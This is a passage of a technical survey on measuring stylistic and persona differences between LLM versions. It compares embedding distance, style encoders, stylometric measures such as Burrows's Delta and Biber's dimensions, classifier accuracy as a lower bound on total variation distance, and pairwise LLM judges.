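If the overall ratings correlate at 0.5 with form and 0.75 with meaning, and form and meaning correlate at 0.4, meaning alone would produce a correlation of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 between form and the overall ratings. Subtracting this from 0.5 leaves 0.2, and dividing by √((1 − 0.75²)(1 − 0.4²)), or about 0.61, gives a partial correlation of 0.33. In the real ratings, the partial correlation was 0.326 for form with meaning held fixed, and 0.714 for meaning with form held fixed. Meaning mattered more, but among pairs with equally similar meaning, people tended to see more similarity when the form was also alike.

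Qiu and colleagues also built three pairs from answers with little in common, editing both answers in each pair to have headings, bullets, bold type and stock phrases. These pairs scored between 1.75 and 2.50 for meaning, below the average of 2.62 for ordinary pairs with low embedding similarity. Yet their overall ratings were 2.13, 2.50 and 2.63, no lower than the ordinary pairs' average of 2.13. The shared layout seems to have made up for some of the difference in content.

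### Is one encoder to blame?

Editing some of the pairs may have weakened any natural link between content and form. Qiu and colleagues also compared embedding similarity with their other measures on all 500 original pairs, using the same encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and two others. The correlation between embedding similarity and matching on list use was 0.139 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and about 0.06 for the other two. For heading use, it was slightly below zero with all three. So the weak link between embeddings and layout doesn't depend on the edits or on one encoder.

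Embeddings do respond to some aspects of form. On the same 500 pairs, the correlation was 0.535 for the mix of parts of speech, 0.392 for paragraph density and 0.323 for the mix of emotions. Some of this may be indirect, since answers that say the same things tend to use similar grammar. But *Focus On Facts* (2026), which tries to train an encoder to ignore style, is based on the premise that ordinary embeddings represent style and content together. A change in an embedding score can therefore be partly due to a change in style, but how much is unknown.

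Embedding scores can differ from people's judgments even when comparing content. In *StructSim*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) showed 12 people with engineering experience a design idea and two variants, and asked which variant was more similar to the original. On 233 questions, two common encoders matched the majority's choice 52% and 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A method that first broke each idea into its purpose, mechanism and implementation matched it 87% of the time.

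The embeddings' average combines two very different results. The better encoder chose correctly 94% of the time when only one variant kept the original's main mechanism and both changed the implementation, but 3% of the time when both kept the mechanism and only one changed the implementation. Random errors would give about 50%, so something, perhaps the wording of the variants, pulled the scores in the wrong direction. Yang and colleagues built many of their questions to be hard for embeddings, so the results would probably be less extreme on ordinary chat replies.

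The good results for shared wording also depend on the kind of text. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), paid writers produced sets of texts that varied in form, with either similar or different content. Scores based on shared runs of words did poorly at distinguishing the two kinds of set. Scores from neural language models did better, but still clearly worse than people. BLEU probably did well in the study by Qiu and colleagues because answers that shared content also tended to share phrases. If a new version reworded all the old version's advice without changing its meaning, BLEU would fall.

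### Embeddings trained on style

An encoder doesn't have to be trained on meaning. Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, trained one to place texts with the same style close together, whatever their content. They chose 40 style features, such as contractions, emojis and the active voice. For each feature they had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of sentences, one with the feature and a near-exact paraphrase without it. Training used these sentences in threes: an anchor a, a sentence p in the same style about something else, and a sentence n in a different style, which half the time was a paraphrase of the anchor. For each group of three the loss is

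max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + 0.1)

where the letters stand for the embeddings. The loss reaches zero only when the anchor is closer to the sentence in its own style than to the other sentence, by a margin of 0.1 in squared distance. When n is a paraphrase of the anchor, matching by topic gives the wrong answer, so the encoder has to learn something about style.

Qiu and colleagues ran StyleDistance on their 90 pairs as a reference. Its scores correlated at 0.554 with overall similarity, 0.415 with meaning and 0.509 with form. It matched the ordinary embedding on meaning and did far better on form, although its 40 features don't include the use of lists or headings. It is therefore a sensible second score for anyone comparing two versions with embeddings.

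StyleDistance doesn't isolate style from content. In one of its tests, it had to choose between a sentence in the anchor's style on another subject and a paraphrase of the anchor in another style. It chose the matching style 72% of the time when the styles differed in formality, but only 29% of the time on average across five features. This is consistent with its correlation of 0.415 with meaning, although some of that correlation may exist because meaning and form go together in the rated pairs. Its special training examples were also single sentences of 10 to 30 words, much shorter than most chatbot answers.

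The choice of style encoder matters too. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested encoders on 96 datasets in seven languages. Encoders trained on meaning consistently failed at style tasks, and no style encoder was best at all of them.

An ordinary embedding can miss large differences in how much the style of a set of texts varies. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with as many by language models on the same topics. With an encoder trained on meaning, the average distance between two essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for the models, so the two sets looked equally varied. With a style encoder, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the models.

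### Comparing the measures on one scale

A difference of 0.1 in cosine distance and a difference of 1,000 characters in length have no common unit. Qiu and colleagues put their measures on one scale with a normalised similarity, N. They collected 30 usable answers to each of 279 prompts from 18 models, after removing instructions about style or format from the prompts. For each measure they computed the average within-model distance W, the average between-model distance D and the average distance R between random answers from the whole collection. Then

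N = (R − D) ÷ (R − W)

The denominator is the gap between a random pair of answers and a pair from the same model. The numerator is the gap between a random pair and a pair from different models. N is 1 if answers from different models are no further apart than answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random answers.

For embeddings, R is 0.895, D is 0.176 and W is 0.101, so

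N = (0.895 − 0.176) ÷ (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 ÷ 0.794 ≈ 0.905

For heading use, a distance is the share of pairs in which one answer has a heading and the other doesn't. This happened in 50.7% of random pairs, 40.4% of pairs from different models and 8.0% of pairs from the same model:

N = (0.507 − 0.404) ÷ (0.507 − 0.080) = 0.103 ÷ 0.427 ≈ 0.24

Embeddings had the highest N of all 25 measures. The last column below divides D by W, which leaves the random pairs out.

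| Measure | Same model (W) | Different models (D) | Random (R) | N | D ÷ W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 | 1.7 |
| Sentence-level matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 | 1.2 |
| List use | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 | 2.2 |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 | 1.1 |
| Heading use | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 | 5.1 |
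| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 | 4.8 |
| Stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 | 3.0 |

Both columns show that models differ sharply in headings and stock phrases, but they give different pictures of embeddings. Answers from different models were 1.7 times as far apart as answers from the same model, yet N is 0.905, which suggests they are nearly identical. N is so high because the random pairs mostly answer different prompts, which makes R large and pushes N towards 1, as happened in the Hivemind dispute. The subject has much less effect on whether a model opens with "Sure!", so R for stock openings is barely larger than D. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the problem for measures that hardly depend on the prompt, and treat N only as a relative ranking.

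The paper sums up the differences between models as "similar things in different words". The BLEU row supports this less strongly than its N of 0.341 suggests. A model rarely repeats its own wording, so the distance between its own responses is already 0.837, and comparing it with a second model adds only 0.102. For comparing two versions of one model, the raw distances D and W are a safer guide than N.

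### Closer by one measure, further apart by another

If embeddings miss part of what distinguishes models, they can also misrepresent how models change over time. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) embedded one answer per prompt from each of 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on prompts asking for unusual uses for objects, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on Infinity-Chat prompts. The researchers concluded that models' creative output may be converging, and suggested adding measures of structure and style.

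Qiu and colleagues compared models from five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), using one model per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The table shows how the average distance between models from different families changed.

| Measure | Change, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | −10.0% |
| Sentence-level matching | +9.6% |
| List use | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
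| Stock opening | +85.1% |
| Stock closing | +169.0% |

The embeddings again show convergence, but sentence-level matching with the same encoder shows divergence of almost the same size. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. Over the same period, models became more consistent with themselves. The within-model distance changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them.

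This growing consistency makes the embedding result harder to interpret, because an uncorrected distance between models can fall simply because each model varies less. Patel and colleagues had only one answer per model and prompt, so they could not correct for this. Qiu and colleagues report average distances both within and between models, which makes the correction possible. For word commonness, the within-model distance fell from 0.097 to 0.080, while the between-model distance rose from 0.138 to 0.183. The corrected distance therefore rose from 0.082 to 0.206, about two and a half times its earlier value, while the uncorrected distance rose by only a third.

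Embedding distance can also shrink during the training of a single generation while differences in style grow. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3, another openly documented model, at matching stages. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after training on example answers, 0.172 after training on preferences between answers from people or programs, and 0.164 at the end. Over the same stages, the two models came to differ more in their use of headings and of stock openings and closings.

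### Comparing a version with its successor

All these distances are between different model families at the same point in time, such as Gemma and Qwen in 2026. None is between successive Gemma releases, so the percentages don't show how much a typical update changes a model. They do show that an embedding score can move in the opposite direction from much of what distinguishes the models' answers.

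A new version could therefore put the same advice under headings, drop its sympathetic opening and end every reply with an offer of further help, while its embedding distance from the old version stayed close to the within-version distance. To catch such changes, researchers should report sentence-level matching, a style embedding and a few direct counts alongside the embedding distance.

The correlations can't show exactly how little an embedding would move if only layout or tone changed. Content also varied in the rated pairs, and a large effect of content can hide a smaller effect of layout. When two versions give nearly the same content, layout and tone may account for much of the remaining distance. Researchers could test this directly by changing only the headings or the tone of one version's answers, embedding them again and comparing the shift with the within-version distance. They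 could easily do this on their own prompts before relying on an embedding score.

The human evidence is also limited to English answers to single prompts, rated by eight people from one university community. With 25 measures and three kinds of rating, about four correlations would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, although the main results pass it by a wide margin. Most of the 18 models in the wider comparison are small open ones, and the three commercial services are lightweight models, so larger systems may behave differently. Model size and architecture also changed between years, so it is hard to say what caused the trends.

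The raters judged how similar two texts were, which is different from judging a model's character. Whether both answers had a stock opening had almost no correlation with the form ratings (−0.007), and the result for stock closings was similar. Yet these habits separate models more clearly than almost anything else Qiu and colleagues measured. A person comparing two answers may overlook one "Great question!", but someone who reads it at the top of every reply for a week may well see it as part of the model's personality.

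## What do stylometric features detect?

Stylometry is the study of writing style through counts. Scholars developed it largely to work out who wrote disputed texts, and still use it that way. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026), for example, applies it to two books of the Bible. Many methods count function words, such as "the", "of", "but" and "you", which hold sentences together and carry little of the subject matter. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains that these words are useful because they occur everywhere, the topic affects them comparatively little, and writers find it hard to control how often they use them.

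These reasons apply fairly well to language models. Two versions that give the same advice can still differ in how often they write "but". A developer may train a model to be warmer, but is unlikely to train it towards a particular rate of "of", so a shift in function-word rates is probably an unplanned by-product of some other change.

### Burrows's Delta

In the early 2000s John Burrows introduced a measure called Delta, which he tried out on verse by 25 poets of the English Restoration. It compares two texts in four steps:

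1. Choose the most frequent words in a reference collection of texts. Burrows took 150.
2. For each word, compute its average rate in the collection and the standard deviation, which measures how much the rate varies from text to text.
3. For each of the two texts, subtract the average from the word's rate and divide by the standard deviation. The result is a z-score.
4. Take the difference between the two z-scores for each word, ignore its sign, and average over the words.

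For n words this gives

Delta(A, B) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ |z(A) − z(B)|

Suppose a researcher pools an older version's answers into one text and a newer version's into another. Here are invented rates per 1,000 words for just three words:

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Older version | Newer version | z, older | z, newer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 10 | 45 | 55 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
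| you | 22 | 8 | 30 | 14 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| and | 25 | 6 | 28 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Delta is (1.0 + 2.0 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 1.17. Most of it comes from "you", which suggests that the newer version addresses the user less.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every word equal weight, as Hoover explains in *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* (2004). Without that step, very common words would dominate the result. Stein and Argamon note in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* (2006) that the averages cancel, because the same average is subtracted from both rates. For "you", the difference is (30 − 14) ÷ 8. The reference collection therefore affects Delta only through the choice of words and their standard deviations.

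Delta can't show how far apart two versions are if the collection contains only one text from each. Each word's standard deviation is then half the gap between its two rates, so every word whose rate differs contributes exactly 2, and Delta comes out at about 2 whether the versions are nearly alike or very different. The collection needs many samples from each version, or texts from other models as well.

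The samples also have to be long. Hoover used about 25,000 words of narration from each novel. The older version's driving-test reply has only 52 words, so a single extra "but" would raise the word's rate by about 19 per 1,000. Stylometric rates therefore describe a version's answers as a group and are of very little use for describing a single answer.

Delta works well on human authors. Burrows tested it on 32 long poems, half of them by poets outside his collection, and it gave the right result for 30. Hoover matched 20 American novels to 22 candidate authors and got 19 right with his best word lists. He missed a novel by Ellen Glasgow, written about ten years after her other two in the test, which some critics consider the first in her mature style. Her style may have changed enough in that time to cause the error.

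Hoover's results improved when he left out personal pronouns. Leaving them out makes sense for identifying novelists, but it would be a mistake when measuring persona distance, because how often a model writes "I" and "you" is part of its stance towards the user.

Delta also needs a baseline, because a sample of a model's texts can have a Delta of nearly 1 from that model's full set. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) summarises an earlier study in which Rudnicka applied Delta to texts about diabetes. A random tenth of ChatGPT's texts had a Delta of 0.92 from the full ChatGPT set and 1.49 from the Gemini set. A tenth of Gemini's texts had a Delta of 0.84 from the Gemini set and 1.45 from the ChatGPT set.

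*Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026) describes a variant of Delta that measures the angle between the two lists of z-scores. This variant ignores the overall size of the deviations, so it would show almost no change if a new version merely exaggerated all its predecessor's habits.

### Biber's dimensions

A list of 150 word differences is hard to interpret. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published multidimensional analysis, a method that reduces many features to a few broad contrasts, called dimensions. He counted 67 features of vocabulary and grammar and used factor analysis, which finds groups of features whose rates rise and fall together across texts. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns belong to one such group because stories tend to use both. A text's score on a dimension is the sum of the standardised rates of the features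 that rise together, minus the rates of any features that fall as those rise.

| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Reference depends on the situation | Explicit reference |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Integrated |

Frequent use of "you", present-tense verbs and verbs such as "believe" moves a text towards the involved pole. The older version's driving-test reply, with its "I'm sorry" and its question to the user, would probably score closer to that pole than the newer version's bullets. This is the first of the six dimensions, and the closest to what people mean by a chatty or dry persona.

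Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used these dimensions to test 16 models. They gave each model the first 500 words of a human text and asked it to continue in the same style, then compared the continuation with what the human had written next. Human texts shift too. On the first dimension, the second parts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first parts. To allow for this, the benchmark score for a dimension is

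(average difference between human and model text) ÷ (standard error of the difference between the two human parts)

The overall score combines the six results by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root.

A standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. With four times as many texts, it would be about half as large, so the same shift in style would get about twice the score. The scores can therefore rank models tested on one collection, but they can't be compared across studies as distances. For measuring persona distance, it would be better to divide by a standard deviation, which doesn't shrink as texts are added.

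Milička and colleagues found that most models moved the texts towards informational writing and explicit reference. Models from the same company usually did not cluster together, whereas *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* found that families tend to cluster. The task may explain the disagreement, because Milička and colleagues measured how well a model imitates someone else's style. That is a capability, and good imitation hides the model's usual style. Computing the dimensions on ordinary answers would make more sense for measuring persona distance.

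They ran GPT-3.5 with a short instruction and with the long system prompt that ChatGPT had used in 2023. With the long prompt, its profile was closer to those of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to its own profile with the short instruction, which matters for any comparison of versions. Temperature had no systematic effect.

### Two generations on the same prompts

Rudnicka and Juzek compared models from different years. They took an existing collection of texts by six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku, two Llama models and Mistral-7B), which they call the 2024 cohort. In 2026 they gave the same prompts to GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral-Nemo, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, matching the sampling settings as closely as they could. The prompts covered climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation, and there were up to 1,000 texts per model on each topic.

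For the texts on health misinformation, the rates of the 150 most frequent words were measured in samples of 10,000 words. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the samples vary most, was then applied to these rates. The first direction accounted for 37.6% of the variation and nearly separated the two cohorts. All six models from the 2024 cohort scored between 5.28 and 10.79 on it, and five from the 2026 cohort scored between −11.34 and −2.14. The exception was Mistral-Nemo, which scored 4.59, but it was released in mid-2024, so its score fits its age.

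Words such as "because", "not", "but", "is" and "real" were typical of the newer style, while "and", "individuals", "significant" and "promoting" were typical of the older one. Rudnicka and Juzek describe this as a move from formal, noun-heavy prose to more direct argument. Some of the 150 words, such as "vaccines" and "theories", relate to the topic, so part of the shift could be in what the models wrote about.

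Rudnicka and Juzek reran the old Mistral-7B twice, with different random seeds. On a map of the first two directions, the two new runs were about 0.13 apart, but both were about 1.7 from the original 2024 texts. Running the same model in a different set-up therefore moved it more than ten times as far as changing the seed did, so 1.7 is the better baseline for comparisons across years. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini are well beyond that baseline, at about 22 apart on the first direction alone.

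Contractions show how differently individual models can change:

| Model | Contractions per million words |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 1,085 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1,236 |
| Claude Haiku, 2024 cohort | 2,550 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30,612 |
| Mistral-7B, original texts | 2,956 |
| Mistral-7B, two reruns | 3,631 and 3,688 |

Rates in the 2026 cohort range from about 1,200 to over 30,000. Haiku's rate rose twelvefold between cohorts. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate is 14% higher than GPT-4o's, but that difference is too small to interpret, because Mistral-7B's rate rose by 23% to 25% even though the model had not changed.

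Gemini 3 Flash mostly uses negative contractions such as "don't", while most of the other models favour forms like "it's". Haiku 4.5 uses both kinds heavily. It also opened 46% of its texts with a safety disclaimer, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Such disclaimers became more common in the Claude line and rarer in the GPT line, and a regular user would be more likely to notice that than a change in how often a model uses "and".

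Even a simple count of contractions can go wrong. Rudnicka and Juzek found eight different characters serving as apostrophes in the texts they examined. If a new version switched from straight apostrophes to curly ones, a count that searched only for straight ones would wrongly drop to zero.

No short list of features will catch every change. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested 14 features on text by people and by eight models in five kinds of writing. Only two, vocabulary variety and how evenly a text spreads its word use, consistently helped separate model text from human text. How useful the others were depended heavily on the model and the kind of writing. A researcher who counted only contractions would find a large effect for Haiku and almost none for GPT.

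Rudnicka and Juzek argue that each model has something like an idiolect (the habits of expression particular to one person) and that prompting can't remove it. The GPT-3.5 result from Milička and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the strong form of this claim, since a system prompt changed the model's style a lot. The result doesn't rule out a weaker form, that models given the same instructions remain distinguishable from one another even if the instructions change them all.

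### Classifiers as a measure of distance

A researcher can train a program to tell two versions apart, without choosing features in advance, and see how often it succeeds on new answers. If the versions answer alike, no program can do better than guessing.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each model to the same prompts. They fine-tuned an embedding model on 10,000 answers per model to identify which model wrote each answer, then tested it on the remaining 1,000. Across GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, it was correct 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. For pairs of these models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%.

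Models in one family were harder to separate. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5% when distinguishing between two models and was 59.8% when distinguishing among all four. However, these models are different sizes from one generation, not successive versions.

Word choice accounts for much of the detectable difference between models. When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words in each answer, accuracy on the five chat models was still 88.9%. Formatting alone gave 73.1%. The first token alone gave around 50%, because models tend to start answers with particular words, such as "Certainly".

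The researchers also had another model rewrite the answers, and trained new classifiers on the results. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. They conclude that models differ in meaning as well as wording. Something distinctive does survive a change of words, and it could include which points a model selects and in what order. But a paraphrase can also preserve length, layout and tone, so content doesn't account for everything that survives.

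Later work supports the main finding and gives figures for actual successors. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) used 799 prompts and simpler classifiers. Across eight families, classifiers using the combined features identified the right model 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 71.9% after paraphrasing, and to 55.9% when the researchers also cut off the beginnings and ends and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy in telling Llama 3.1 70B from its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, was only 66.4%, against 50% for guessing.

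A classifier in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) also identified model families more accurately than individual models, naming the correct family for 80.4% of texts and the correct model for 49.6%.

Accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. Modarres and colleagues found that accuracy across the eight families was 95.3% on requests for arguments or advice and 35.9% on requests to rewrite a text, where the prompt determines most of the answer. *Beyond Via* (2026), which reuses the code by Sun and colleagues, also found that accuracy varied with the prompt. The driving-test question asks for advice, so it is the sort of prompt on which models are easiest to tell apart.

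Modarres and colleagues also simulated a series of small updates. They trained a small set of additional weights on mathematics problems and added it to a Llama model at increasing strengths. At most strengths, the classifier could barely distinguish the model from the version at the next lower strength, but its accuracy in distinguishing the model from the original rose steadily. A provider's updates could add up in the same way, so comparing each new version with a fixed early one, as well as with its immediate predecessor, is useful.

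### What an accuracy of 66% implies

Accuracy is exactly related to total variation distance, a standard distance between distributions. Let P(S) be the probability that the older version's answer falls in a set S of possible answers, and Q(S) the same probability for the newer version. The total variation distance is the largest difference between P(S) and Q(S) over all sets S. It is 0 if both versions give each answer with the same probability and 1 if they have no possible answers in common.

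A classifier defines such a set, namely all the answers that it labels "newer". It is right about the older version with probability 1 − P(S) and about the newer one with probability Q(S). Its balanced accuracy a is the average of the two:

a = ½ × (1 − P(S) + Q(S))

Rearranging gives Q(S) − P(S) = 2a − 1. The total variation distance is the largest such gap over all sets, so it is at least 2a − 1. The best possible classifier would make the two equal, and a weaker one gives a lower bound. The table applies this to some of the pairwise results, in which each model supplied the same number of answers.

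| Pair | Study | Accuracy | Total variation distance, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | Sun and colleagues | 97.2% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 72B | Sun and colleagues | 85.5% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Modarres and colleagues | 67.6% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | Modarres and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | Sun and colleagues | 63.1% | 0.26 |
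| Llama 3.1 8B with two sampling methods | Sun and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.19 |

The last row compares outputs from a single version, generated once by always taking the most likely token and once by random sampling. Changing only the decoding method produces a measurable distance.

The two Llama results at 70B or above may be well below the true distances. Sun and colleagues had over ten times as many answers per model, and their classification accuracy rose with more training data. The bound holds only for accuracy on answers the classifier did not train on, and a small test set adds error to that measurement.

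A more basic drawback of total variation distance as a measure of persona is that it depends on how often answers differ, not how much. Suppose the newer version ends every reply with "Let me know if you need anything else!", the older version never does, and they are otherwise identical. A program that checks for this sentence can identify which version wrote a reply with an accuracy of 1, so the total variation distance is also 1, the same as between a kind version and a cruel one. If the newer version used the sentence in 90% of replies and the older in 5%, the accuracy would be ½ × (0.95 + 0.90), or 92.5%.

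The opposite error, understating an important change, is just as easy to make. In the earlier example of a version that stops sympathizing with upset users, 2% of the prompts came from such users. If nothing else changed, the distance over all prompts is at most 0.02, and even a perfect classifier would identify the version correctly at most 51% of the time. By this measure, the loss of sympathy would appear far smaller than the added closing sentence.

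Some features that distinguish models are unrelated to how they write. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method for identifying a model among 94 candidates from its one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color".

A researcher can test for a trivial marker by deleting it from all the answers, retraining the classifier and seeing how far accuracy falls. In the example, deleting the closing sentence would bring accuracy down to 50%. If accuracy stayed at 90%, the versions would differ in other ways too, and the researcher would then look for those differences. Accuracy is most useful for this kind of search and for checking whether the versions differ at all.

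### Encoders trained on authors

Style embeddings combine aspects of the two approaches. Like a classifier, an encoder learns which features matter, but it learns them from other writers and can then measure the distance between any two texts. It is usually trained on texts with known authors. *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (2023) defines the goal as a cosine similarity of 1 between texts by the same author and 0 between texts by different authors.

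An encoder trained toward this goal can rely on topic, because people tend to write about the same things repeatedly. For example, it can match a cycling enthusiast's posts by their mentions of bicycles. Patel and colleagues say that LUAR, a widely used authorship encoder, depends partly on content, and they warn against using it to judge whether a rewritten text has changed in style.

In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022), Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen tried to keep a style encoder from relying on topic. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes their method, which uses posts from 100 Reddit forums. The encoder has to pick which of two posts has the same author as a given post. The wrong choice can come from the same conversation as the given post, so matching by topic is unreliable. The resulting embeddings were more independent of content than those from earlier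 methods, though not necessarily fully independent.

StyleDistance also only partly separates style from content, which may reflect a limit of the whole approach. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the two can be separated at all.

Comparing model versions is easier than comparing human authors because both versions can answer the same prompts. The topic is then the same, so any content that leaks into the style embedding distorts the comparison less. Differences in the advice the versions give can still affect the score, as can gaps in the encoder's training data. For example, an encoder trained on forum posts may not have learned to detect differences in headings and bulleted lists.

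## How does a judge compare two versions trait by trait?

To find out whether the newer version's driving-test reply is colder, more formal or just shorter than the older one's, a researcher can ask a judge to rate or compare the replies on a named trait. A style encoder may place the two replies far apart, but the distance doesn't show how they differ.

### Ratings and pairwise judgments

Suppose the researcher shows the judge one reply at a time and asks it to rate the warmth from 1 to 10. The older version's reply gets an 8 and the newer version's gets a 5. These absolute ratings give a rough idea of the size of the difference, and adding another version requires rating only that version's replies. But the judge has to apply the same scale in hundreds of separate requests, and it may use only a few of the available values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*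 (2026), a judge that rated answer quality used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied.

In a pairwise judgment, the judge sees both replies and chooses the warmer one, so it needs no scale. In the same study, a judge compared 7,000 pairs this way. It nearly always chose one reply over the other, and its choices revealed differences that the coarse ratings had hidden. *Who can we trust?* (2026) also describes pairwise judgments as generally more stable than ratings and closer to human judgment.

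Pairwise comparison doesn't always work better than direct rating. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) attributes the advantage of comparisons to where the scores fall on the scale. Once the researchers adjusted for that, comparisons ordered the papers no better than ratings did. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), a model's direct ratings beat scores computed from people's pairwise choices. When the two methods ordered a pair of texts differently, four other people judged the pair blind. Excluding ties, they sided with the model's ratings in all but one case.

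Pairwise judgments have their own faults. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), which tested judges on software tasks, found that they often changed their verdict when the two answers were swapped. Researchers therefore randomise the order or run each comparison in both orders. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that a judge can also be inconsistent across pairs, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge comparing warmth might do this if it noticed an apology in one pair, a closing question in the next and an exclamation mark in the third.

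The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, which is why *SCAN* (2025) avoids pairwise evaluation. Ten models make 45 pairs, while comparing each of them with one fixed reference needs only ten, but the results then depend on the reference. A researcher who cares only about one update can compare the old and new versions directly, since they make a single pair.

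### Preset traits and discovered traits

Researchers also have to decide which traits the judge looks for. With a preset list, they can ask the same questions about every new version, but they will miss any habit that isn't on the list. Findeis and colleagues mention a habit that few people would have listed in advance: in 2026, OpenAI reported that flawed personality training had made its models mention goblins excessively.

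In VibeCheck, Dunlap and colleagues use GPT-4o to find traits, showing it two models' answers to five prompts at a time and asking for clear, separate ways in which they differ. Each proposed trait comes with a description of its low and high ends, such as formal and friendly. The system keeps the most frequently proposed traits and passes them to two cheaper judges, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-70b. For each pair of answers, a judge gives 1 if model A's answer is higher on the trait, −1 if model B's is, and 0 if they are alike or the trait doesn't apply. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and its score becomes 0 if its choice depends on the order. VibeCheck then averages the two judges' scores and rounds halves away from zero, so if one judge's score is 0, the other's score decides the result.

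The average over all pairs is the trait's separability score. If A's answer is friendlier in 60 of 100 pairs and B's in 20, the score is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. VibeCheck drops traits that barely separate the models and traits on which the two judges agree little more than chance would produce. It measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

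A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. VibeCheck drops traits with a kappa below 0.2. For pairs where the remaining traits don't show which model wrote which answer, it then looks for new traits that might.

When Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, repeating the discovery step improved accuracy. Discovered traits identified the model correctly 68.7% of the time after one round and 80% after three. A preset list of ten traits reached 72.1%, which was better than one round of discovery but worse than three. Among the top ten discovered traits, the judges agreed least on the use of personal pronouns, with a kappa of only 0.32. Using a judge for a trait like that makes little sense, because a short program could count "I", "we" and "you" exactly.

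*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for inferring rules from data that records which of two answers people preferred, but not why. A language model looks at each choice and proposes rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar rules by their embeddings and keeps one from each group at random. A judge then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, voting for one answer or marking the rule as not relevant. The method discards rules that don't help to reproduce the original choices, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones. In a test with invented preferences (cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon over raspberry ice cream), the rules it produced often closely matched those preferences.

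The same steps can find differences between versions if each pair is labeled by which response the new version wrote instead of which one the person chose. By default, the method discards rules relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, to avoid overly specific ones. In the earlier example, this would discard a rule describing the loss of sympathy, because only 2% of the prompts came from upset users.

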